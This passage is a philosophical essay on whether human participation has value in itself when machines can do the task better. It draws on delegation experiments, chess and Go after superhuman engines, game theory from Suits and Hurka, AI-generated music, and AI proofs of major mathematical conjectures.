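Ferreira and colleagues report that the average premium among Bartling and colleagues' Swiss participants was 27 points. In France and Japan, it ranged from 19 to 42 points depending on the version of the game, or between 50 cents and about one euro at the French exchange rate, and 89% of the 274 principals had a positive premium.

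Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, note that Bartling and colleagues found a larger premium when more money was at stake. This is some evidence that people aren't just indulging a whim they would drop if it became expensive, though even the top prize in the replication was worth only €14. The premium was also larger when the interests of principal and agent were more closely aligned. This counts against the view that people keep decisions only because they distrust whoever would take over, since a principal has least reason to fear an agent who wants the same things.

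### Betting on one's own answer

Participation also includes doing the work, and people seem willing to pay for that too. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, offered people a choice between a bet that paid if they answered a quiz question correctly and a bet that paid if a partner answered a different question correctly. Many people overrate themselves, so the experimenters first asked participants to estimate both chances. If participants had wanted only money, they would have chosen the bet they thought more likely to pay, which would have meant betting on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of the expected earnings from the bets.

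An earlier version of the study, *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), reports large differences between people behind these averages. Each bet paid $20. Of the 69 participants whose choices between money and control were consistent, 45 had a premium of zero on the more cautious of two estimates. Another 18 had a positive premium, averaging about $3 a bet, and six would pay to avoid depending on themselves. The less cautious estimate raises the number with a positive premium from 18 to 45.

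Some participants faced a version of the equal-results test. Of the 45 with a premium of zero, 26 gave both bets the same chance of paying in at least one choice, and 19 of those 26 bet on themselves in every such tie. The freebie problem applies here too, since choosing oneself in a tie costs nothing. When the estimated chances differed by more than 20 percentage points, almost everybody took the better bet. This pattern fits the formula V = R + wP if w is positive but small.

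The 8% to 15% estimate may be too low. Owens and colleagues rewarded participants for accurately estimating their chances of answering correctly, but under their method, a higher estimate also made a participant's pay more likely to depend on her own answer. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters*, found that under this kind of method, people report beliefs 18% higher than their true beliefs in order to gain control. If the quiz-takers did the same, some of their apparent overconfidence was also a desire for control.

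It was an odd taste for control, though, because people wanted to bet that they would do well but disliked betting that they would do badly. Failing a question on purpose is easy, so a bet on failure gives a person more control over her earnings than a bet on success. Many participants probably wanted to bet on their own competence, which has more to do with self-image than with control.

### What people are paying for

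Bartling and colleagues could not tell whether principals disliked being subject to someone else's decision or enjoyed making decisions that affected someone else. Ferreira and colleagues separated these motives by changing who would decide if the principal did not. In one version it was a person. In another it was a computer program and no other person was involved, so the principal had nobody to dominate and nobody to be dominated by. In the last version a program decided on behalf of a person who received the payoff but had no say. The average premiums, in points, were:

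| Who would decide instead | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 41 | 19 |
| A program, with no other person involved | 37 | 41 |
| A program acting for a person | 42 | 31 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that principals wanted to carry out their own decisions, a motive they call self-reliance. The premium would have been higher against a person than against a program acting for one if principals had wanted independence from other people. If their motive had been power, it would have been higher when a program acted for a person than when it acted for nobody. Neither pattern appeared reliably in either country.

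People therefore paid to keep a decision even when it would otherwise have gone to a machine rather than a person. But the machine set its effort at random and always chose the project that favoured the agent's side, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would pay to keep a decision from a machine they knew decided better than they did.

Neri and Rommeswinkel reached a different conclusion by auctioning the right to decide. Bidders valued the right, beyond its effect on their payoffs, at about 20% of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The experimenters varied what the right gave its holder so that they could distinguish a liking for freedom (having one's own preferences determine one's own outcome) from a liking for power (having them determine someone else's outcome) and a dislike of interference (having someone else's preferences determine one's own outcome). Dislike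 of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the analysis.

A program with no preferences cannot interfere in this sense, so on Neri and Rommeswinkel's account the premium should have disappeared when only a program was involved. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of when people paid. Their principals had already chosen a project and an effort level, so delegating meant giving up a plan they had made, whereas bidders in the auction paid before they had chosen anything. If that is right, part of the premium in the delegation game comes from people's attachment to their own plans, and people who get used to receiving plans from a machine might not feel it.

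*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* proposes that people want to be the author of an outcome. It cites a 2016 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people would use an algorithm that predicted far better than they did only if they could have a small effect on its predictions. If a small effect is enough, the term wP misrepresents the value of taking part, because most of that value comes with the first small share. A hospital board could then preserve most of it by changing a handful of the machine's allocations each year, with almost no lives lost. But a person satisfied by a token role may only want to feel involved, and an instrumentalist would count that feeling among the results.

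Some people do want power when an experimenter offers it separately. In a game from *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2017), a player could accept $12.30 for herself and the same for a partner, or pay up to $2 for the right to set the partner's payment anywhere between nothing and $16.30. Later she could buy the same division of money without the right to set it. About 28% of players paid for the right to choose the partner's payment but would not pay for the division itself. *Who Wants Power* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) found a similar taste for power in general population samples from six countries. People with a stronger taste for it tended to view authoritarianism more favourably and care less about equality. If a board member values her seat because she likes power, that gives patients no reason to keep her.

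### Handing everyday tasks to AI agents

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed US adults from April to July 2026 about machines that people might really use. Respondents rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do it completely, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). On five-point scales, they also rated their trust in the AI agent, the savings they expected, and their worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do the activity. Most of the tasks were unpaid, so fear of losing a job, which affects workers' views of automation, probably had little effect on their answers.

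Respondents wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of the 2,601 ratings and none of it in 16%. They were keenest to delegate travel, with an average of 2.40, and least keen to delegate mental health and emotional support, at 1.51. The model estimated the effect of each rating while holding the others constant:

| One point more of | Change in desired automation (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | +0.473 |
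| Expected savings | +0.074 |
| Worry about lost fulfilment | −0.077 |

Worry about fulfilment therefore mattered about as much as money and about a sixth as much as trust. Moving from no worry to extreme worry lowers the predicted answer by 0.3, less than a third of the distance between "a moderate amount" and "a lot", while moving from no trust to complete trust raises it by 1.9. If people come to trust AI agents more, the study gives little reason to expect that worry about fulfilment will stop them from delegating most everyday tasks.

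Worry about fulfilment is only an indirect measure of how much people enjoy taking part, and nobody in the survey had to give anything up. Respondents were also not told that the AI would do the task as well as they did, so some doubts about quality may remain even after the adjustment for trust. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, perhaps because using AI weakened their attachment to the task or because they had never been attached to it.

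Only 8.8% of the usable written answers included an explicit request for the review, approval or final say that Wheeler and colleagues emphasise. All the written answers came from people who wanted at least some AI involvement.

A bargaining experiment comes closer to measuring what people give up to decide for themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared AI advisors, AI coaches and AI delegates that negotiated on people's behalf, and found a mismatch between the kind of help people preferred and the kind they performed well with. Those who preferred an advisor liked staying in control, although it took more mental effort than using a delegate. The paper calls this a control premium and suggests that full delegation reduces people's sense of autonomy, but that explanation came after the results. Some participants who rejected AI help wrote that they did not trust AI bots, so distrust may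 explain part of the mismatch.

### From what people want to what is good

Economists use "intrinsic value" more broadly than philosophers do. In these experiments it covers whatever people will pay for beyond the payoffs, including the pleasure of deciding and pride in a correct answer. Both of these belong in R rather than in wP. An instrumentalist can accept that the Swiss principals valued deciding at 27 points and still say they were paying for a pleasant feeling.

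An experimenter could get closer to w by ensuring that principals never learned whose plan had gone ahead. If they still paid to decide, they could hardly be paying for the satisfaction of knowing that they had decided, though they might enjoy expecting to decide. But even then, their payment would be evidence only that people value deciding for its own sake, as Langton's miser values money, not that deciding is intrinsically valuable.

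A preference-satisfaction theorist, who holds that a person's life goes better to the extent that she gets what she wants, will still count the premium. If a principal would give up 27 points to make a decision herself, then making it is worth 27 points to her, whether the wish came from evolution, her upbringing or vanity. A debunking explanation threatens people who treat their wish to decide as evidence that deciding is good, but on the preference theory the wish itself makes deciding good for her, so its origin doesn't matter. Owens and colleagues similarly write that money people lose by overrating themselves is easy to see as a harm, but that it is unclear whether money they give up for control is a harm at all.

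The theory supports participation only if people want to participate. If people who grow up among capable machines stop wanting to decide, then on the simplest version of the theory they lose nothing by not deciding. Some versions count only the wishes a person would keep if she were fully informed. Some exclude wishes to dominate others, and so would exclude part of what Pikulina and Tergiman measured.

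The theorist also has to count everyone's preferences, including the hospital patients' wish to live, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the board members' wish to decide is stronger.

The patients themselves might want people to allocate the beds, but they would be asking for a human board to decide for them, and almost all of this research measures what people will pay to decide for themselves. The closest evidence comes from the study by Ferreira and colleagues, which compared handing a decision to a person with handing it to a program. Japanese principals needed 41 points in compensation for giving the decision to a program and only 19 for giving it to a person. French principals needed slightly more for a person than for a program.

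## Chess and Go after machines became unbeatable

The French and Japanese principals kept their decisions rather than delegating them to a program that set its effort at random. Chess and Go players have spent years alongside programs that can beat any of them, and most have kept playing.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterwards, a person working with an engine (a chess-playing program) could still beat an engine alone. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had engines, largely because they were better at getting good analysis out of the machines. The advantage of adding a person shrank as engines improved, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled the engine was usually making a mistake.

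Those teams included a human to improve the results, and that reason held for about twenty years. Losing it doesn't seem to have put people off chess. Chess.com had 250 million registered users in early 2026, according to *State of Chess* (2026), and they played 23,035,551 games against each other on 17 February alone. Many of those accounts must be idle, since 23 million games need at most 46 million players. People are also willing to play against machines. Watson reported in *Chess Boom Hits New Heights With 1 Billion Games Played In February* that 480 million of the site's 1.06 billion games in February 2023 were against the computer.

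In Go the change was more abrupt. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that this was a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible. Lee retired three years after the match.

Lee Sedol has given several reasons for retiring. In 2019 he said that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). By 2024 he was saying that he had stopped enjoying the game (Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sedol*, 2024). He explained himself most fully in a Korean newspaper interview (연, *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, 2026). He said he had wanted to advance the technique of Go and show other players the way, but could not once he had to follow the AI. He had also learned Go as an art with no right answers, and he felt that players now studied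 it from an answer sheet.

Losing first place matters to very few people, because almost nobody who plays Go was ever going to be the best at it. Lee's wish to advance the game is more interesting, because professional Go did produce knowledge of how to play, and AlphaGo could supply more of it than he could. To that extent, he stopped for an instrumentalist's reason. That reason doesn't apply to the millions who play without ever discovering anything.

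### How professionals played after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured how the quality of professional Go play changed. They used KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person, to score more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move the professional made and after the move KataGo rated best. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that lowers the chance of winning by 3 points compared with KataGo's choice scores 97.

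Scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in the records. Players began to make these novel moves earlier, and the moves got better. The table shows average scores compared with an ordinary move before AI, adjusted for the player and the stage of the game:

| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After |
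|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Professionals used to lose about 0.6 of a percentage point when they departed from known sequences of moves, and afterwards they lost only about 0.1. These amounts are small for one move, but each player makes about thirty of the first sixty moves.

Memorising the machine's moves probably doesn't fully explain the players' improvement, because the 60% or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and memorising the best replies at that stage is impractical because 99% of games differ from all earlier games by move 21. Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes around 2016 may have contributed. They also rated moves with a program of the kind that players now study with, which may overrate players who have learned to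 play like it.

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* is gloomier. It reports that professionals now train every day by replicating AI moves instead of developing a style, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, matches the AI's choice more than 37% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because about 40% of the moves in Shin and colleagues' game records, which go back to 1950, matched KataGo's choice, although the two percentages may cover different parts of the game. Lee's complaint still holds, because a player can learn a great deal from a machine and play better than anyone in history without discovering anything the machine couldn't already have shown them.

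### Unnecessary obstacles

A better machine usually makes the slower way of doing something pointless. Games are an exception, and Bernard Suits's philosophical dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) explains why by defining playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The full definition has three parts. The player pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient means of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there by hand. The player accepts those rules because they make the activity possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine meets the first two conditions but not the third, since he would use the machine if he had one. His harvesting is therefore work rather than a game.

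On this definition, a new and more efficient means cannot make a game pointless, because players have already agreed to do without efficient means. A climber may not take a helicopter to the summit, so faster helicopters do not weaken the reasons to climb. Likewise, a chess player may not ask an engine for the next move, so her reasons for playing do not depend on whether the engine is slightly or vastly better than she is.

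Unlike a helicopter, an engine also plays chess, by the same rules, and wins. Suits's definition explains why the engine is no threat as a shortcut, but it was as a rival that the engine bothered Lee. Players can deal with a rival who is too strong by changing the rules, as people of unequal strength already do. In the summer of 2026 Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, a head start of about 18 points, and won two of them. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told the game designer Frank Lantz that the sponsors hope to hold a match every year and gradually strengthen KataGo's settings. With a suitable handicap, the outcome of a match between the best human and an engine can always be uncertain.

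### Why difficulty might be good in itself

Suits's definition explains why people might sensibly keep playing, but not why playing is good. In *Games and the Good* (2006), the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas each offered an explanation. Hurka argued that difficulty itself makes success valuable.

The first of his two arguments starts from the idea of an achievement. Tying a shoelace is not normally an achievement, while building up a successful business is, and a greater one than making a single sale. Difficulty largely explains these differences. If achievements are good in themselves, as many philosophers believe, difficulty is a large part of what makes them good.

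The second argument draws on Nozick's experience machine. Hurka concludes that people inside it lack a good he calls rational connection to reality. This good consists of knowledge, where a person's beliefs match the world, and achievement, where she makes the world match her goal through more than luck. He thinks the best knowledge explains many other things, and so the best achievements should be those that organise many smaller ones.

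In Hurka's illustrative model, each achieved goal is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose a chess player wins through two plans, each of which required two smaller successes. The four small successes are worth 1 each, the two plans 3 each and the win 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected successes would be worth 7. If she carries out both plans but loses through bad luck, she keeps 10. Complex activities are difficult because more can go wrong and there is more to keep in mind, so the features that make chess hard also make it valuable. The model also explains why making a task harder does not always make it more valuable, since digging a garden with a teaspoon makes the work longer but no more intricate.

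Hurka adds that if difficulty is good, then loving it for its own sake is also good, and that people who play for the challenge love difficulty in this way.

John Tasioulas replied that play, not achievement, is the primary good in games. He argues that winning a game is a worthwhile achievement because playing is already worthwhile. This seems right for a family's holiday card games, which are hardly difficult. C. Thi Nguyen, whose view Hurka discusses in a later review, emphasises that games let players experience aesthetic qualities in their own activity, such as elegance or harmony. All of these goods require the player to take part, so a stronger machine cannot replace them.

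An instrumentalist can say that people play for fun, but New Statesman (2019) objects that fun does not explain why we admire excellent players or why players feel proud. If the instrumentalist counts pride as another result, the equal-results test needs a case in which the pride is the same too. Suppose a woman wins a chess tournament because, unknown to her, all her opponents lost on purpose. She feels as much enjoyment and pride as she would after a real victory, and she never finds out. Most people would say that she has missed something. Someone who agrees has a reason to value achievement apart from its effects, although the debunking explanation of agency also applies to that judgement.

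### Games with patients

No one needs a checkmate, so no one is worse off when a person takes five hours to reach one that an engine could have found in seconds. In the formula V = R + wP, human play causes no loss in R for participation to outweigh, so any positive w is enough to favor it. We can therefore infer very little about the size of w from the survival of chess.

A region that keeps its hospital board because it wants people to decide has a goal, saving lives, and a rule that forbids the most efficient means of reaching it. If it accepts the rule just so that people can go on deciding, allocating beds has become a game by Suits's definition. That would be harmless if only the board members cared about the result, but the patients care too. Unlike chess players, who accept the rules of their game and bear the consequences of their own mistakes, the patients may never have accepted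 the board's rule, and three more of them die each year because of it.

The defender of the board can reply that medicine and government matter more than games, so people lose more when they stop doing them. Hurka partly agrees. He compares winning a high-level chess tournament with freeing a nation from oppression through equally difficult political activity. Freeing the nation is better for the nation, but he thinks it is also a better achievement in itself, because its goal was worth reaching. The term cRP in the longer formula represents this added value, since it makes participation worth more when the results are good.

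The board's work may not have this extra value, however. Hurka describes what utopia lacks as the good of producing valuable things "that would not otherwise exist". If a better machine is idle, it could have saved most of the 97 lives that the board saves. The board can still claim to have saved them, as the woman who grows beans can claim to have fed her neighbours. But the region made the board necessary by leaving the machine switched off, and it cannot count that as a service to the patients.

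### Whether a life of games is enough

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher proposed that people in a society without work could organize their lives largely around games. These would include chess and golf, but also other low-stakes activities, on or off computers, in which people could still master difficult skills, make friends and show good character. The idea resembles Bostrom's artificial purpose, but Danaher recommends building a society around it.

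Suits had already argued that games would be everyone's main activity in a utopia that met all practical needs. One of his utopians builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Hurka doesn't accept that games are the highest good, and points out that Suits's utopians could act out farming and medicine but could not feed or cure anyone who would otherwise go hungry or stay ill. He still thinks such a world could be better on balance than one in which people's work is needed, just as a world without suffering is better even though it has no room for compassion.

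Suits gave the strongest doubt to the Grasshopper, who defends games throughout the book. Near the end, the Grasshopper has a vision of utopia's downfall. Some of its people decide that life is hardly worth living if everything they do is only a game. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by machines, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. They convince others, and eventually they outlaw the machines, and in time everyone forgets that carpentry and science were ever games.

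The story serves an instrumentalist well as a satire on her opponents, because the utopians want to be needed, invent reasons why they are, and then pass a law that makes it true. Her opponents can reply that the utopians had plenty of difficulty, skill and company, and still felt that something was missing. If the Grasshopper is right about how people would react, Hurka's goods are not enough to satisfy them, because they want something to depend on their work.

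The ban does make people needed. Without the machines, a family without a carpenter has no house, and the carpenter is no longer deceiving himself when he says that people need him. Whether the ban is foolish depends on what people lose by it. If the houses are draughty and all the adults in them voted for the ban, they have chosen to give up some comfort to be useful, but their children, who did not vote, will be cold too. Danaher's utopia avoids this problem because it keeps the machines running, but for the same reason it cannot make people feel needed, except by one another.

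Friends and teammates may be able to meet much of a person's need to be useful. A football team depends on its goalkeeper even though a machine could keep goal better, because the rules exclude machines. She is useful to her teammates, although they have all chosen to play a game that nobody needs. That would probably be enough for many people, but not for someone like Lee, who wanted to contribute something to Go that would outlast his own games.

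### What audiences want from performers

Spectators don't play, so their interest in a game needs a different explanation from the players'. The Top Chess Engine Championship has set programs against each other since 2010, and they play better than any person can, but it has a tiny following compared with a human world championship. The comparison is not quite fair, because engines draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers make them begin from unbalanced ones, and few spectators can follow the reasons for their moves. Spectators don't object to machines as such. Morse told Lantz that games between top Go professionals and AI programs are quite popular online, even though one leading program wins about 90% of them while giving the professional a two-stone handicap.

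The official broadcast of the 2026 world chess championship used AI to help viewers follow a match between two human players. ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) describes a move predictor, estimates of each player's winning chances and graphics showing how the players used their time. A viewer can therefore know that a player has made a mistake before the player does, and people evidently still want to watch him try to work it out.

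Music is a harder case for human performers because listeners want the sound itself. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that by October 2026 the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks made up only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone had manipulated the count to collect royalties. If that rate still held, real listening to AI music could be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

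Those figures do not show that listeners rejected the music after hearing it. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations and playlists, and its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) attributes the low share of streams to the company's measures. New tracks by unknown musicians rarely attract many listeners anyway.

A 2025 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, commissioned by Deezer, comes closer to an equal-results test. In a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, 97% could not tell the difference, yet 45% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music and 80% of all respondents wanted it labeled. Many people therefore care about a song's origin even though they cannot hear the difference. Some of them will be thinking of musicians' incomes, which is a concern about results. To exclude that concern, the survey would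 have needed a question about AI songs whose earnings went to human musicians.

Caring who performed is not quite like a taste for aniseed, which a person can lack without making a mistake. Suppose a spectator admires the winner of a brilliant chess game, then learns that he had an engine's moves whispered in his ear. The moves are the same, yet she stops admiring him and thinks she was wrong to have admired him, whereas nobody decides they were wrong to enjoy aniseed. Her admiration depended on a false belief about what the player had done.

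This suggests that spectators are responding to achievement, but it does not establish that achievement is good in itself. People who watched skilled neighbours closely could learn from them and choose better allies, and they would have gained nothing by admiring a fraud. A sceptic can therefore explain why admiration is so sensitive to cheating without assuming that what people admire is valuable in itself.

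The two views differ most about future generations. Suppose a generation raised on AI music stops caring whether a singer exists. If the old preference for human singers was a taste, these listeners have acquired a different one, and they may enjoy their music more than their grandparents did. But if it was a response to value, they are missing something, even though they wouldn't notice and their grandparents would struggle to explain what it was.

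## Mathematics after machine proofs

Lee Sedol gave up Go partly because he could no longer add anything to it. Mathematicians have even more reason to mind being unable to contribute, because most of their job is adding to what people know. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several of the theorems that mathematicians and computer scientists had most wanted to prove themselves.

### Three proofs

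On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once, among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. Imagine a puzzle with many cells, in which each clue joins two cells and the symbol in one fixes the symbol in the other. If some solution satisfies every clue, a computer finds it easily by guessing one cell and following the clues. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes hard as soon as a few clues conflict. With enough different symbols, no fast method can then tell a puzzle in which some solution satisfies 99% of the clues from one in which no solution satisfies even 1%. (This assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, as nearly all experts believe.)

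Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that computer scientists cared about the conjecture because it implies that, for many practical problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is too hard. Suppose someone wants to split a network of people into two teams with as many friendships as possible between the teams. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. Because the conjecture is true, guaranteeing 88% is as hard as finding the best split.

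On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In a simple version from Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the number of primes up to n is about what it would be if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error on the scale of the square root of n. For n = 1,000,000, this rule predicts about 78,627 primes. There are 78,498, so the error is 129, well under the square root of n, which is 1,000.

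Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. It compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid of 30 rows and columns, both formulas have about 2.7 × 10³² terms, but a shortcut that depends on the minus signs gives the determinant in fewer than 30,000 steps. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications it needs for a grid of n rows and columns grows faster than any fixed power of n. The fastest known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, far more than the proofs show to be necessary.

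All these proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. People have barely begun to read them. Alpöge's proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and he published no readable paper with it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would be over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking and the real length was about 60,000.

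### What mathematicians felt they had lost

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as her husband, Aaronson, had known her. On the night of the release, she texted him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and relied on a bizarre new code, "some alien craziness". She added that mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out. Henry Yuen had a similar experience in August. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) describes his mixed feelings about OpenAI's latest results, including one on a problem that had led to some of the work he is proudest of.

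A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson replied that open problems are there for anyone to solve, and that the group had given no reason why holding back would benefit the public rather than mathematicians' careers. He seems right that the group could not demand that OpenAI hold back, since mathematicians who want a problem left alone are asking everyone else who is curious about the answer to wait for them. But mathematicians may still have lost something that nobody owed them.

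Someone who spends a career on a conjecture usually wants to know whether it is true, understand why, and be the first to prove it. Moshkovitz now knows that the conjecture is true, as she had always believed, and she may come to understand why, but she can no longer be the first to prove it.

### Who has achieved something?

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process that competently causes a product. The process is difficult if it takes intense effort, and it is competent if the person understands well enough how her actions bring about the product. Someone who opens a safe by spinning its dial at random all night has made an effort but has not opened it competently. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise a person's will and reason, so an achievement can be valuable even if its product is worthless.

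A person who proves a hard theorem alone satisfies both conditions. Andrew Wiles, for example, worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in an attic for seven years and understood how each part of his argument contributed to the conclusion.

Directing an AI can also be hard work, but it is less clear that the director causes the proof competently. If all she knows is that rewording a request sometimes helps, she understands where the proof came from about as well as a patron understands how the fresco he commissioned was painted. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. In a passage Aaronson quotes, they acknowledge that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They write that they then verified the argument and made it simpler and clearer,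 and that work, rather than the discovery, is their achievement.

Alpöge's case is harder to judge. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits him with "judicious and patient prompting", and Alpöge has written that Claude far outpaced him toward the end, which suggests that he kept up earlier on. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 but forbid it to prove Theorem A. That is hard to fault as a rule about what to permit, but for credit it matters which of the two was the hard part.

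Checking a proof can be an achievement too, but what it produces is assurance that the theorem is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 verifying every step of a manuscript by Johan Håstad. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing". Software has since made that kind of assurance easy to get. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports downloading all of OpenAI's Lean proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them.

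On Bradford's account, someone who re-proves a known theorem without looking up the proof achieves as much as the first person to prove it, because neither of her conditions requires being first. If a mathematician worked out her own proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2030, after Claude had already proved it, her achievement would be as great as if Claude had never existed, provided that knowing the result had not made her task much easier. Machine proofs therefore leave people free to achieve things in mathematics, much as chess engines left them free to win games, but they make it tempting to use a method that involves less achievement.

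In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe an achievement gap, in which work with machines produces something valuable but no person deserves much credit for it. It is the counterpart of what AI ethicists already called a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person deserves the blame. An achievement gap opens when automation takes over so much of the process that what people still do requires little effort or skill, or makes little difference to the result. This can happen even if everyone keeps their job, so the loss is separate from unemployment.

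In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) imagines such a gap. He asks an AI to prove P ≠ NP, rewrites its proof so that people can read it, and acknowledges that his contribution was mostly exposition. He then wonders whether he would get the $1 million Millennium Prize for the problem. Giving him full credit for solving it seems wrong, and Danaher and Nyholm would say the same of giving it to anyone else. This would not trouble an instrumentalist, because the world has the proof either way and the prize money can go to something useful.

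Unlike Bradford, Danaher and Nyholm require an achievement to produce something valuable, so on their view a second proof of a known theorem is a lesser achievement unless it is better than the first. Second proofs are often better. Fortnow, for example, writes that he only really understood Håstad's result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante proved it differently.

### Proofs nobody understands

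William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand and think clearly about mathematics. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand. Thurston thought the proof caused controversy mainly because a long list of cases did not help people understand why the theorem was true, rather than because they doubted the proof.

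On that view, Alpöge and Claude have left the work unfinished. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. McBurnett also quotes Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on solving a problem first and more on digesting proofs, so that each result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

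Thurston once had an effect on a field a little like OpenAI's in October. Early in his career he proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers, so quickly that other mathematicians left the subject and warned their students away from it. He later decided that he had misjudged what his colleagues wanted. He had given them answers, but they wanted to understand the subject themselves, and they also needed theorems of their own to prove because their profession depends on credit. When he made his next big advance, on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining it and left more for others to do.

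Machine proofs threaten mathematicians' credit for a theorem more than their understanding of it. Any number of people can understand the same theorem, and a machine can help them. Fortnow, for example, asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. But credit depends on being first, and only one person or team can be. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the AI proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. Their result would have been just as much of an achievement in Bradford's sense a month later, so they were presumably hurrying for the credit. Mathematicians also lose the satisfaction of being needed if the theorem would have been proved without them.

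Two old stories that Aaronson retells illustrate the difference between wanting to know whether a theorem has been proved and wanting credit for proving it. David Hilbert said that if he woke after a thousand years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. G. H. Hardy, on a ship he feared might sink, sent his colleagues a telegram claiming to have proved it, so that the world might believe a proof had sunk with him. Claude could have satisfied Hilbert's curiosity, but it could not have given Hardy the credit he was joking about.

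Thurston's view supports the intrinsic value of human participation less than it seems to. Understanding is a result, so it counts toward R in the formula V = R + wP, and an instrumentalist can value it as highly as Thurston did. Suppose an AI explained the Unique Games proof so well that a student could grasp in an afternoon what Moshkovitz had sought for years. The student would have the understanding Thurston wanted for her, even though no person had done the research.

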